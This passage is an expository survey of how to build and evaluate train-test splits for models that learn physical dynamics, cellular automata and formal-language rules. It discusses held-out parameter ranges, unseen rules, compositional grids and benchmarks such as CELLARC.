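The interval between measurements limits what can be recovered from a sequence. An oscillator that turns 45° between measurements produces the same values as one that turns 405°, because a full turn brings it back to the same point. A solver can predict the next measurement in either case, but not what happens in between. *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which *d* + 1 equally spaced, noise-free observations determine a linear differential equation with *d* variables. One condition is that the system does not oscillate. The paper cites an earlier proof that, for oscillating systems, no number of equally spaced observations from a single run is enough to determine the equation.

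A varying time step can also undermine a train-test split. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) describes a generator for frictionless oscillators that reserves some frequencies for testing. It picks each oscillator's time step between zero and one full period, so the angle per step can be anything from 0° to 360°, whatever the frequency. If the test sequences use the same procedure, their positions follow recurrences that also occur in training, and only the velocities, which grow with frequency, can be new.

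Changing the sampling interval can also make a familiar kind of system unfamiliar to a model. Won's further training covered oscillations lasting 10 to 60 samples. On recordings from an electronic circuit whose oscillations last about nine samples, the retrained model had an error of 0.629, higher than before the further training. When Won resampled the same recordings at three times the rate, the error fell to 0.268. ARX had an error of about 0.08 at both sampling rates.

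Designers must also decide how to present numbers to the model. Converting numbers to discrete tokens rounds them, which has much the same effect as noise. If each token covers a range of 0.2, the last value of 2, 2, 1, 0 could be off by 0.1, as in the noise example. The format can also affect the kind of error a model makes. Lai and colleagues found that over long forecasts Chronos, which turns values into tokens, tended to repeat stretches of its context, while their own model, which reads short runs of unrounded values, drifted towards the average. A dispute over what models learn from planetary orbits also involves tokenisation.

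Cellular automata need no rounding, but turning a grid into a single line of tokens separates neighbouring cells. Guo and Liu trained a small transformer on one fixed rule, Conway's Game of Life. When the model encoded each cell's position along the line, it completed 39.1 per cent of eight-step rollouts without an error, and 95 per cent of its mistakes were at the edges of the grid. When it encoded row and column separately, it completed every rollout without an error. The first result alone could be mistaken for an inability to learn the rule.

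### How researchers sample training systems

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds models of systems from their recorded inputs and outputs. Traditionally, engineers fit a separate model to each system. For in-context system identification, they train a single network on many simulated systems, and the network infers how each new system behaves from the inputs and outputs in its context.

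Rufolo, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for System Identification*, built each training system from two random linear parts with a random nonlinear distortion between them. Each linear part has between 1 and 10 poles, numbers that determine how it decays and oscillates. They drew the size of each pole (*r* in the worked example) uniformly from 0.5 to 0.97 and its angle (*ω*) uniformly from 0° to 90°. They also randomised the input signals and added a little noise to the outputs.

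Drawing *r* uniformly mostly produces oscillations that decay quickly. An oscillation halves in size at every step when *r* = 0.5 and about every 23 steps when *r* = 0.97, but only about 8 per cent of draws between these limits give a half-life above ten steps. *Customizing Sequence Generation with Multi-Task Dynamical Systems* (2019) avoids this by drawing the half-life and calculating the decay from it.

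Test results depend on the inputs as well as the systems. When Rufolo and colleagues applied their network to a simulated chemical reactor with a type of input absent from training, its typical error was 1.249 on outputs with a standard deviation of 1, which is worse than predicting the average. They then briefly retrained it with the new type of input but the original family of systems, and the error fell to 0.242, so much of the original error came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the unfamiliar dynamics.

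The number of distinct systems in training can determine whether a model learns to identify new ones, as the experiments with 4 and 8,000 simulated carts showed. Rufolo and colleagues drew 32 new systems at every training step, for 3 million steps. A network they trained from scratch on only 800 reactors began to overfit after about 4,000 steps. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes, in a simplified mathematical setting, a sharp threshold in task diversity below which the model memorises the training tasks and above which it can handle new ones from context.

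Lai and colleagues made eight training sets of equal size to separate the effect of diversity from that of the amount of data. The most varied set contained one run from each of about 20,000 systems, and the least varied contained 128 runs from each of about 156 systems. Errors on 9,300 unseen systems fell as the number of training systems rose.

More variety doesn't always help. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen tasks rose only from about 12 to 17 per cent as the number of training tasks grew from 1 to 16. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 33 per cent. The tasks were few and didn't come from one family with different parameter values, so learning some of them may have revealed little about the others.

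## Holding out parameter values and whole rules

Suppose a generator produces oscillators that turn by between 20° and 60° at each step. A designer can hold out dynamics in three ways. The mildest is to omit angles between, say, 35° and 45° from training and then test on 40°. A harder test uses 80°, which is outside the training range. The hardest uses a rule that never occurred in training, such as one in which each value depends on the last three values instead of the last two.

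This order is only a rough guide to difficulty. A model can fail on a wide gap in parameter values but pass on an unseen rule that closely resembles the training rules. The designer therefore also needs to know how far each test case is from the training cases.

### Simulated balls

Kang and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested both gaps in the training range and values outside it. They used Box2D, a program that simulates solid objects in two dimensions, to make 32-frame videos of 3.2 seconds of motion. Each video shows a ball moving horizontally at constant speed, two balls of different sizes and speeds meeting head-on and bouncing apart without losing energy, or a ball with a horizontal velocity falling under gravity. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass.

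The models were diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They had between 22.5 million and 456 million parameters and were trained on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Kang and colleagues trained each model from scratch so that it could not have learned about motion from other videos. The exception was a component that compresses the videos, which they had trained beforehand on ordinary images and footage.

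To score a generated video, they found the centre of each ball in every frame by averaging the positions of the pixels of its colour, and took the change from one frame to the next as its velocity. The error is the average difference from the simulator's velocity:

*e* = (1 / (*N*·|*T*|)) × Σ |*v*(*i*, *t*) − *v*₀(*i*, *t*)|

Here *v*(*i*, *t*) is the measured velocity of ball *i* in frame *t*, *v*₀(*i*, *t*) is the true velocity, and the sum covers all *N* balls and all |*T*| scored frames. A ball that should move at 2 but moves at 2.5 throughout gives an error of 0.5. The error excludes frames where a ball is partly out of view, and for collisions it includes only frames after the impact.

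Even the true videos have a measured error of about 0.010 for a single ball at constant speed, and compressing and restoring them raised it only to 0.0105. Large errors therefore do not come from the compression component.

### Speeds outside the range

The training speeds ran from 1 to 4 and the radii from 0.7 to 1.5. To test outside these ranges, Kang and colleagues used speeds from 0 to 0.8 and from 4.5 to 6, and radii from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 1.5 to 2.

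Within the training ranges, larger models and more data reduced the error. For a single ball at constant speed, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million. Outside those ranges, the 310-million-parameter model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high, and scale made no consistent difference. An 89.5-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and the 456-million-parameter model was no better. This is not very surprising, since extra videos from the same ranges add more examples of speeds between 1 and 4 but none of a ball moving at 5.

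The kind of mistake behind an error of 0.427 is harder to identify. If the test speeds are evenly spread, a crude predictor that gives every ball the nearest speed from training will be wrong by an average of 0.6 for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones. The model's average error is lower than either figure, but the test set also includes balls with a familiar speed and an unfamiliar size, for which the crude predictor makes no error. Reporting each kind of case separately avoids this ambiguity. For collisions, Kang and colleagues distinguished six kinds, from a single radius outside its range to both radii and both speeds all outside their ranges.

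Fast balls also differ from the training cases in how many frames can count towards their score. The simulated world is 10 units wide, so a ball at speed 6 crosses it in less than 1.7 seconds, and at most about half of the 32 frames can count.

The test may also be unfair, because a law that agrees with Newton's at speeds from 1 to 4 but differs at 5 fits the training videos just as well. Only a preference for simple laws makes "the ball keeps its speed" the right answer outside that range. Kang and colleagues call the failure understandable and point out that scientists took centuries to formulate the laws of motion.

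*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a model trained first on ordinary videos and then on simulated falls, throws and slides. Its acceleration error nearly doubled, to 6.15, when tested with higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction. Further training that rewarded motion that followed Newton's laws reduced the errors on these cases, even though none of them appeared in that training. The reward already contained the form of the laws, so the improvement shows that a model can extend laws it has been given, but not whether it could have found them itself.

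### Testing at several distances

The error in one test region may not be typical. In *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance between the training and test regions. Their system, DynaDiff, takes a few frames of an unfamiliar flow and generates the weights of a small network that predicts how the flow will continue. One test used flow past a cylinder, controlled by a characteristic length and the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity. The researchers trained on high values of both parameters and tested on low values of both, while reducing the share of environments seen in training.

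| Share of environments seen | Poseidon | GEPS | DynaDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| 70% | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.107 |
| 60% | 0.568 | 0.183 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 0.674 | 0.654 | 0.228 |

Poseidon is a large network that uses the same weights for every environment, while GEPS adapts some of its weights to each new one. Poseidon had a lower error than GEPS at 90 per cent but a higher one at 70 per cent, so a test at either setting alone would have given a misleading ranking. The errors also rose abruptly, at 60 per cent for Poseidon and 50 per cent for GEPS, and a test that stopped just short of those points would have made both methods look fairly robust.

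### Gaps inside the range

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on balls with speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training balls. With a narrower gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. It also improved when they put some of the missing speeds back while keeping the number of videos at 200,000.

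For collisions, they treated the initial speeds of the two balls as coordinates on a plane and cut one or more square holes out of the training region. The models did almost as well inside the holes as on familiar speeds, but made large errors outside the convex hull of the training speeds (the set of all weighted averages of training cases).

A model's success evidently depends on the width of the gap between training values as well as on whether the test value lies inside their convex hull. In the first experiment, the model failed at a speed of 2.5, even though that speed is inside the hull of the two narrow bands.

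Success in the holes also requires less than it seems to. If two balls with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ collide at velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂, the first ball leaves with velocity

*v*₁′ = ((*m*₁ − *m*₂)·*v*₁ + 2·*m*₂·*v*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

For fixed masses, this is a weighted sum of the two initial velocities. If a pair of speeds in a gap in the training data is a weighted average of the pairs around it, its correct outcome is exactly the same weighted average of their outcomes. A model that blends nearby cases in this way will get it right without having learned anything about energy or momentum.

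A gap in the masses would be more revealing. Suppose a ball of mass 1 moving at 2 meets another moving at −2. It rebounds at −2 if the other ball has mass 1, and at −4 if the other has mass 3. Averaging these two results gives −3 when the other ball has mass 2, but the correct answer is −3.33. It is worth checking whether averaging across a gap gives the right answer before using that gap in a test.

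### The mirrored videos

Kang and colleagues also examined how models fail. They trained two models on videos of balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 and tested them on speeds from 1 to 2.5. One model's training videos showed balls moving only from left to right. In the test, this model kept the balls moving right but tended to make them go too fast. The other model's training set also included mirror images of the videos, in which the balls moved left. This model sometimes made a slow ball turn round immediately after the opening frames.

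They conclude that the models are case-based, a term Hu and colleagues had used for language models doing addition. On this account, a model imitates the training video that best matches the opening frames, and for a slow ball that is sometimes a mirrored video.

The reversals are strong evidence that the model had not learned that a moving ball keeps its velocity, but weaker evidence that it copies the closest training case, because that depends on how closeness is measured. A ball moving right at speed 1 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest training ball moving right, and by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. A model that copied the training case with the nearest velocity would therefore never reverse the ball. The model may instead compare images. A ball at speed 1 moves less than three pixels during the three opening frames, so its direction may be hard to detect.

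Mirroring also puts slow test balls inside the overall range of training velocities. With the mirrored videos, the training velocities run from −4 to −2.5 and from 2.5 to 4, so a ball moving at 1 falls in the wide gap between them. The same applies to part of the main experiment, because Kang and colleagues mirrored their training videos by default. The test balls with speeds from 0 to 0.8 therefore had velocities between those of training balls moving left and training balls moving right, and only the fast test balls had velocities outside the range.

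### Measuring distance between parameter values

The simplest measure of distance is the difference between a test value and the nearest training value. If the test values fall in a gap within the training range, the designer should also report the gap's width as a share of the whole range. With several parameters, it helps to state how many lie outside their training ranges and whether the test point falls inside the convex hull of the training points.

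Equal differences in a parameter don't always mean equal differences in behaviour, though. If an oscillator keeps a fraction *r* of its amplitude at each step, raising *r* from 0.50 to 0.52 hardly changes how quickly it dies away, but raising *r* from 0.97 to 0.99 triples its half-life.

For a more meaningful measure, the designer finds the training system with parameters closest to the test system's, runs both in the generator from the same starting state, and calculates the difference between their paths with the formula used for the model's error. For the ball at 2.5 in the wide gap, this distance is 1.25. For a ball at 4.01 it is only 0.01, no more than the error of the measuring method, so that ball would be useless as a test.

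The designer can then plot the model's error against this distance. If the model follows the rule, the error should stay roughly flat as the distance grows. If it substitutes the nearest training system, the error should roughly equal the distance.

### Rules never used in training

When a whole rule is held out, the model has to work out the dynamics from its context. In an early test of this kind, Burtsev used automata in which a cell's next value depends on five cells, giving about 4.3 billion possible rules. The training set had 950,000 sequences and the test set 100,000, with no rules in common. The transformer predicted 96 per cent of the cells in the next row correctly. If the errors were independent, it would get all 20 cells right in about 44 per cent of rows.

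When Burtsev trained transformers to predict further ahead without producing the rows in between, accuracy fell to 80 per cent for two steps and below 75 per cent for three or four. A model given the rule as part of its input also got only about 75 per cent at three and four steps, so the difficulty was in applying the rule several times in one go rather than in finding it. Adding layers helped. Testing a model with the rule supplied therefore helps show whether its errors on unseen rules come from failing to infer the rule or failing to apply it.

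Guo and Liu separate these abilities more systematically. They call each rule a world and compare three tasks. In the easiest, every sequence follows the Game of Life, so the model needs to learn only one rule. In the "seen worlds" task, the sequences are new but their rules occurred in training. In the "unseen worlds" task, the rules come from the half they kept out of training.

A model receives eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid and generates the next eight. The rollout counts as correct only if all 512 generated cells are right. The main scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

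| Model | Game of Life | Seen worlds | Unseen worlds | Unseen worlds, by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 19.0, 18.8, 19.0 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 100% | 28.7% | 25.8% | 17.8, 28.6, 31.2 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 100% | 86.7% | 85.6% | 92.6, 76.4, 87.8 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 100% | 39.5% | 37.3% | 49.0, 4.1, 58.9 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 100% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 4.1, 84.7, 69.2 |
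| 2 layers, plus neighbourhoods | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8, 99.9, 99.9 |
| 4 layers, plus neighbourhoods | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9, 100, 99.9 |

No model in the table scored more than four percentage points lower on unseen worlds than on seen ones, so the low scores in the "unseen worlds" column are not mainly failures to generalise. The six-layer transformer had trouble inferring any rule from context, including rules it had trained on.

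Its three runs also varied widely around their average of 37.3 per cent. One scored 4.1 per cent, which is what a model gets if it ignores the evidence in the context, while the other two scored 49.0 and 58.9. One of the eight-layer runs got stuck in the same way. Training for five times as long didn't help the stuck runs. Guo and Liu had predicted that accuracy would rise with model size, but it did not. The deeper transformers were also wider, so we can't tell from these results whether depth itself was a problem.

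Strict scoring also matters. The convolutional network got 96.3 per cent of individual cells right, so it would have seemed close to a solution by that measure.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of a small change to the input. Along with each cell's value, the model receives the 3 × 3 block of cells around the same position in the previous frame. This puts each outcome next to the pattern that produced it, so the model does not have to learn to match them. The ordinary convolutional network did badly even though it receives all eight frames at once, so access to the neighbourhoods is not enough. A convolutional network designed to process each pair of successive frames together completed 99.7 per cent of its rollouts on unseen worlds. As with the tree networks in SQOOP, people supplied a useful part of the structure, so the near-perfect scores are little evidence of what a standard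 transformer would learn.

The scores also depend on removing sequences whose context doesn't contain the answer. Guo and Liu built one network by hand to look up every pattern correctly. It completed all the rollouts in the filtered test but only 80.3 per cent in an unfiltered one, because some contexts there didn't contain the answer.

In their test with table entries withheld from the context, a model could infer the missing entries because changing the centre cell always reversed the outcome when three or four neighbours were 1. A small model designed to retrieve matching patterns, which had been perfect on unseen worlds, fell to 42.2 per cent, whereas the four-layer transformer with the added neighbourhoods reached 97.2 per cent. If the context shows every pattern, a model can pass the test by looking up what happened last time, without having learned anything about the family of rules.

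### How new is an unseen rule?

For automata, the most obvious measure of distance between two rules is the number of table entries where they differ. The convex hull doesn't help, because every entry is 0 or 1, so no rule is a weighted average of other rules.

By this measure, the unseen rules are fairly close to the training rules. Every rule in Guo and Liu's family has 18 neighbours that differ from it in a single entry. Guo and Liu train on a random half of all the rules, so a held-out rule has about nine neighbours in the training set, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 262,000. In Burtsev's much larger family, the closest training rule usually differs from a test rule in three or four of 32 entries. A designer who wants more distance can choose the test rules first and then remove from training all rules that differ from any of them in three entries or fewer. With 18 entries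 and 100 test rules, this removes at most 98,800 rules and leaves plenty for training.

Some entries affect the sequence more than others. In Guo and Liu's grids, each of the two rarest patterns accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of cells, so two rules that differ only in the entry for one of these patterns will often produce identical sequences. As with parameter values, the designer can run the test rule and its closest training rule from the same starting grid and count the cells that differ.

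Different rules can also be equivalent. Exchanging all the 0s and 1s turns one rule into another that behaves identically apart from the colours, and in one dimension, swapping left and right turns a rule into its mirror image. Counting equivalent rules as one reduces the 256 elementary automata to 88 distinct kinds. Kazemian and colleagues kept their training, validation and test rules in separate pools, which is the minimum for such a test. A stricter test would also keep each rule in the same pool as its mirror image and its colour-swapped version. Gray's experiment instead removed one entry of a rule and left the rest in training.

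### CELLARC

*CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025) is a benchmark built around more varied automata, with two to six colours and rules that depend on three to seven neighbouring cells. Each task gives five examples of a row and what it becomes after one to three steps, and the model must predict the outcome for a sixth row. The benchmark has 95,317 training tasks and two test sets of 1,000 tasks each.

The "interpolation" set is a random sample of tasks like those in training, so the name does not refer to a gap in any parameter. For the "extrapolation" set, Lžičař selected the hardest tasks by combining three measures:

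- Coverage is the share of the patterns in the sixth row that also appear in the five example inputs.
- Langton's λ is the share of entries in the rule table that lead to something other than a chosen background colour. Low values tend to produce rows that quickly go blank, and high values more chaotic ones.
- Entropy measures how evenly a cell's values are spread over the colours as the automaton runs.

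The scores are percentages of cells, not of complete answers.

| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours from the task | 29.7% | 17.6% |
| Most common colour in the task | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Lookup table built from the examples | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Transformer, examples in context | 51.0% | 28.3% |
| Transformer, learned code for each task | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 (100 tasks per set) | 62.3% | 48.1% |

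The best small transformer lost 25.6 points between the two sets. Always choosing the most common colour lost 22.2 points, even though this baseline learns nothing from training. Most of the transformer's drop probably happened because the harder tasks use colours more evenly, which makes any guess less likely to be right. Its lead over this baseline is a better measure of generalisation, and that shrank from 7.6 points to 4.2.

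That transformer learned a separate code for each task. The version that had to infer the rule from examples in its context did barely better on either set than always guessing the most common colour, so there is little sign that it inferred the rules. GPT-5, a leading language model in 2025, did much better on the extrapolation tasks, although an estimate from 100 tasks is less precise.

The selection also changed the mixture of rules. Totalistic rules, in which the outcome depends only on the sum of the cells' values, make up about 24 per cent of the training tasks but 87 per cent of the extrapolation set. The extrapolation set therefore largely tests one family already seen in training, in its most chaotic form. Lžičař acknowledges this and suggests test sets with a balanced mixture.

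The examples in a typical extrapolation task show only about half of the patterns that the answer depends on, and a lookup table can't fill in the rest. A model that recognises a totalistic rule sometimes can, because patterns with the same sum, such as 0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0, have the same outcome. If no such regularity applies, no method can determine the answer from the examples.

Lžičař first tried to define the extrapolation set by λ alone, but λ had a correlation of only about 0.2 with model performance. For some lookup methods, the correlation between performance and coverage reached 0.9. λ describes a rule's own behaviour and coverage describes how much of the answer the context contains, so neither measures how far a rule is from the training rules. A designer needs to report both coverage and the distance to the nearest training rule, because either can make a task hard.

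### A held-out fluid equation

Differential equations have no table entries to count, but a designer can compare them term by term. Li and colleagues trained DynaDiff on flow past a cylinder, a chemical-like reaction–diffusion process, and a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations and driven by a wave-shaped force. They tested it on Kolmogorov flow, which they describe as a completely unseen physical law.

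Written in terms of the vorticity *ω*, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point, the last training system and the test system are:

Training: ∂*ω*/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)*ω* = 0.01·Δ*ω* + *f*

Test: ∂*ω*/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)*ω* = (1/*Re*)·Δ*ω* − 3·cos(3*y*)

The terms on the left describe how the flow carries the vorticity along, and the term with Δ describes how viscosity spreads it out. These terms are the same in both equations apart from a coefficient. 1/*Re* is 0.01 in training and ranges from 0.004 to 0.02 in the test system. The main difference is the driving force, which pushes the fluid in horizontal bands instead of diagonal waves in the test system. The test system also has a much smaller domain and a time step eight times as long, so the coefficients are not directly comparable. Still, testing on this system is closer to testing on a new parameter value than on a new law.

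The score is the number of steps for which the structural similarity between the predicted and true flows stays above 0.8, where 1 means the two images are identical.

| Method | No data from the new system | After training on one sequence from it |
|---|---|---|
| MPP | 10.1 | 38.7 |
| Poseidon | 12.7 | 33.2 |
| DPOT | 14.0 | 41.4 |
| DynaDiff | 15.9 | 46.5 |

DynaDiff did best in both columns, but only the first column tests an unseen system. The methods differ by less than six steps in that column, while a single sequence from the new system added more than 20 steps to each method's result. The three training systems evidently lacked much of the information needed for the new one.

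It is also unclear how good 15.9 steps is. Li and colleagues could check by starting the Navier–Stokes simulator from the same frame, with its original driving force, and counting how many steps it stays above 0.8. If it lasted about 16 steps, a model could match DynaDiff's result without any information about the new force.

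## Holding out combinations of known parts

Bahdanau and colleagues' *k*, the number of different parts each part is paired with in training, can also be used to control the difficulty of tests on dynamics. In the recurrence family, the parts are the decay rate *r* (the fraction of its amplitude an oscillation keeps at each step) and the frequency *ω* (the angle it advances per step).

### A grid of decay rates and frequencies

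Suppose the generator uses six decay rates (*r* from 0.70 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05) and six frequencies (*ω* from 10° to 60° in steps of 10°), which makes 36 systems. In training, the designer pairs each rate with exactly *k* frequencies and each frequency with exactly *k* rates. The table assumes 360,000 training sequences at every setting.

| *k* | Training systems | Test systems | Sequences per training system |
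|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 12,000 |
| 6 (control) | 36 | 36, with new starting values | 10,000 |

At *k* = 1, each decay rate occurs with only one frequency in training, so a model needs to identify only one of them and can fill in the other from memory. Suppose training pairs 0.70 with 20° and 0.90 with 60°, and a test system has a rate of 0.70 and a frequency of 60°. The context −2.92, −0.61, 1, 1 determines the rule, and the next value is 0.21. A model would predict 0.09 if it identified the frequency and used the rate paired with it in training, or 0.83 if it identified the rate and used the frequency paired with it. The designer can work out both wrong answers for all 30 test systems in advance, and then tell from the errors which parameter the model relied on.

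This test is fair even at *k* = 1, because four noise-free values normally determine the rule. It would not be fair to a model that received only labels, such as "rate 3, frequency 5", and had to infer what each label does from the other systems that share it. The coefficient *a* equals 2*r*·cos(*ω*), so its values at three corners of a rectangle in the grid determine its value at the fourth. For example, *a* is 0.90 for (0.90, 60°), 1.69 for (0.90, 20°) and 0.70 for (0.70, 60°), so for (0.70, 20°) it must be 0.70 × 1.69 / 0.90, or about 1.3. At *k* = 1, training never includes more than two corners of any rectangle, so the labels don't determine *a* for an unseen combination.

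In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained networks on tasks that each combined several modules. The networks did worse on new combinations if some group of modules had appeared only with one another. Rare modules also lowered the scores, but a few especially common ones did not. A grid with *k* = 2 can contain such isolated groups if the designer divides it into three separate blocks of two rates and two frequencies. From *k* = 4 upwards, isolated groups are impossible because each block would need at least four of the six rates.

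The choice of pairs also affects whether the test requires extrapolation. If the lowest rate goes with the lowest frequency, the next with the next, and so on, the six training systems lie on a straight line. Every test system is then outside their convex hull, so a failure could be due to extrapolation. With *k* = 2 or more, the designer can put all four corners of the grid into training, so every test system is inside the hull. At *k* = 1 there is room for only two corners, but shuffling the pairs at least avoids the straight line. There are 720 possible one-to-one pairings, so it is worth trying several.

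The table is also flawed because its test systems change with *k*. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues avoided this in an image benchmark in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026). They reserved 20 per cent of all possible objects for a single test set and drew three training sets of decreasing variety from the rest. In the grid, the designer can set aside six systems that use each rate and each frequency once, and report the score on those six at every *k* from 1 to 5.

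No two systems in this grid follow the same recurrence, but some of their sequences are hard to tell apart. An oscillation with a rate of 0.70 loses 97 per cent of its amplitude in ten steps. A model that predicts values near zero from then on will appear correct even if it has inferred the wrong frequency.

Pruthi and colleagues show that partial overlap between test and training series can greatly raise scores. Their transformers trained only on final answers scored near zero when the test excluded any series whose outputs matched those of a training series on at least 1 per cent of inputs. The score was 84 per cent when the test excluded only series that matched on at least 95 per cent. For dynamics, the designer can run each test system and its closest training system from the same start and score only the steps where they clearly differ.

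### Kang and colleagues' falling objects

Kang and colleagues tested new combinations of whole objects. Each video shows a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as a jar, a fixed bar or a standing stick, which fall, collide and tip over. Each of the 70 possible sets of four types is a template. The researchers trained video models on 6, 30 or 60 templates, with 100,000 videos of each, and held out ten templates for testing. The objects start at rest, so the models received only the first frame.

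The objects were too irregular for software to track reliably, so ten people watched 100 generated videos of unseen templates and 120 of familiar ones, and judged from first impressions whether each obeyed the laws of physics.

| Model | Templates in training | Implausible, familiar templates | Implausible, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
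| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

At least six templates are needed to show every pair of object types together. Each type has seven possible partners and appears with three of them per template, so it must be in at least three templates. Eight types appearing three times each fill 24 places, or six templates of four. Six templates are enough if the eight types are split into four groups of two and every two groups are combined into a template.

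The model trained on six templates had therefore seen every pair of types, but it still produced implausible videos two-thirds of the time. Six templates can include at most 24 of the 56 possible groups of three. Three objects in a heap may behave in ways that can't be seen with any two of them, so it isn't obvious that pairs are the right "parts" for this system.

The 60-template test is also much easier because more of the training templates closely resemble the unseen ones. Each unseen template has 16 neighbours that differ from it in one object. If the ten test templates were chosen at random, about 14 of those neighbours would be in the larger training set on average, compared with one or two in the smallest.

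In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models on images and varied the minimum number of attributes that a test image shared with its closest training image. They kept the number of training images and combinations the same. Accuracy usually rose with the number of shared attributes. When the test used attribute values absent from training, no model did well on any of the six datasets. The description of a split with three or more parameters should therefore include the minimum number of shared values, because a test system that shares two values with a training system is likely to be easier than one that shares only one.

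The human raters judged whether the videos looked plausible, not whether they matched the simulation. Some plausible videos ended differently from the simulation, so the share of wrong predictions was probably higher than 10 per cent. With 100 videos, the difference between 18 and 10 per cent is also uncertain, though the fall from 67 per cent is far too large to be chance. The typical faults were objects that vanished and bars that broke and then rejoined.

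### Which attribute the models preserved

Kang and colleagues also ran what amounts to the *k* = 1 test on a two-by-two grid of colours and shapes. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares moving at constant speed, then gave it opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the object kept its colour but changed its shape, so blue balls became squares and red squares became balls.

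They repeated this for other pairs of attributes. When a model had trained on small red balls and large blue ones, for instance, the ball kept its colour and changed its size in all 202 test cases. They used these comparisons to rank the attributes by how strongly the models preserve them, with colour first, then size, velocity and shape.

A control experiment suggests that the conflict between attributes caused these changes. When all the balls were red, so colour predicted nothing, the models reproduced even extreme sizes and speeds accurately. The mistake is also consistent with the training data, because at *k* = 1 every video fits both "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are balls".

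Kang and colleagues suggest that the order depends on how many pixels would have to change. Turning a ball into a square affects only the corners, while turning it from red to blue affects nearly every pixel. To check this, they replaced the square with a ring, which is much harder to turn into a ball. The models no longer always preserved colour, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. The models therefore probably don't have a fixed preference for colour. The order may also not carry over to sequences of numbers, where a designer would have to test again whether a model preserves decay or frequency.

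### Events combined in space and time

The model generated some new combinations correctly. In one training set, each video showed either a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, or the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When both objects were moving in the opening frames of a test, the model generated both motions correctly. In another training set, half the videos showed two balls colliding and the other half showed the red ball bouncing off a wall. Given two balls about to collide near a wall, the model generated the collision and then made the blue ball bounce off the wall, although only the red ball had done so in training.

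Kang and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how often the models succeeded. They also found that the red ball sometimes disappeared after a collision when no training video had shown it bouncing. The successful case in space is relatively easy, because the square and the ball don't affect each other and a model can handle them separately. In the recurrence family, by contrast, decay and frequency jointly determine every value.

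### Prompts that break one of two rules

The parts can also be rules. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained sequence models on strings that always obeyed two rules, then gave the models a prompt that had already broken one. They use the term "rule extrapolation" for following the other rule in this situation. In one of their six artificial languages, a string must contain equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, and all the *a*s must come first. The prompt *bbaab* breaks the rule about order, but a model can still equalise the numbers by adding one *a*.

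The table shows the share of completions that followed the unbroken rule, averaged over five seeds. LSTM is a recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer design that also carries a state from step to step. The last column shows how often the transformer followed the same rule after ordinary prompts.

| Unbroken rule | Broken rule | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Transformer, ordinary prompts |
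|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of *a*s | Starts with *b* | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% | 39% |
| Even number of *a*s | *b*s before *a*s | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% | 16% |
| Equal *a*s and *b*s | *a*s before *b*s | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% | 100% |
| Equal *a*s, *b*s and *c*s | Alphabetical order | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% | 100% |
| Square brackets nested | Round brackets nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% | 97% |
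| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% | 100% |

No design did best on every language. The transformer did not follow the rule reliably even on ordinary prompts, so its low scores in the first two rows are not failures of extrapolation. The rows on equal numbers are more informative, because there the transformer was perfect on ordinary prompts but often broke the rule about numbers when the prompt broke the rule about order. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy each model reached during training, so these figures somewhat overstate performance.

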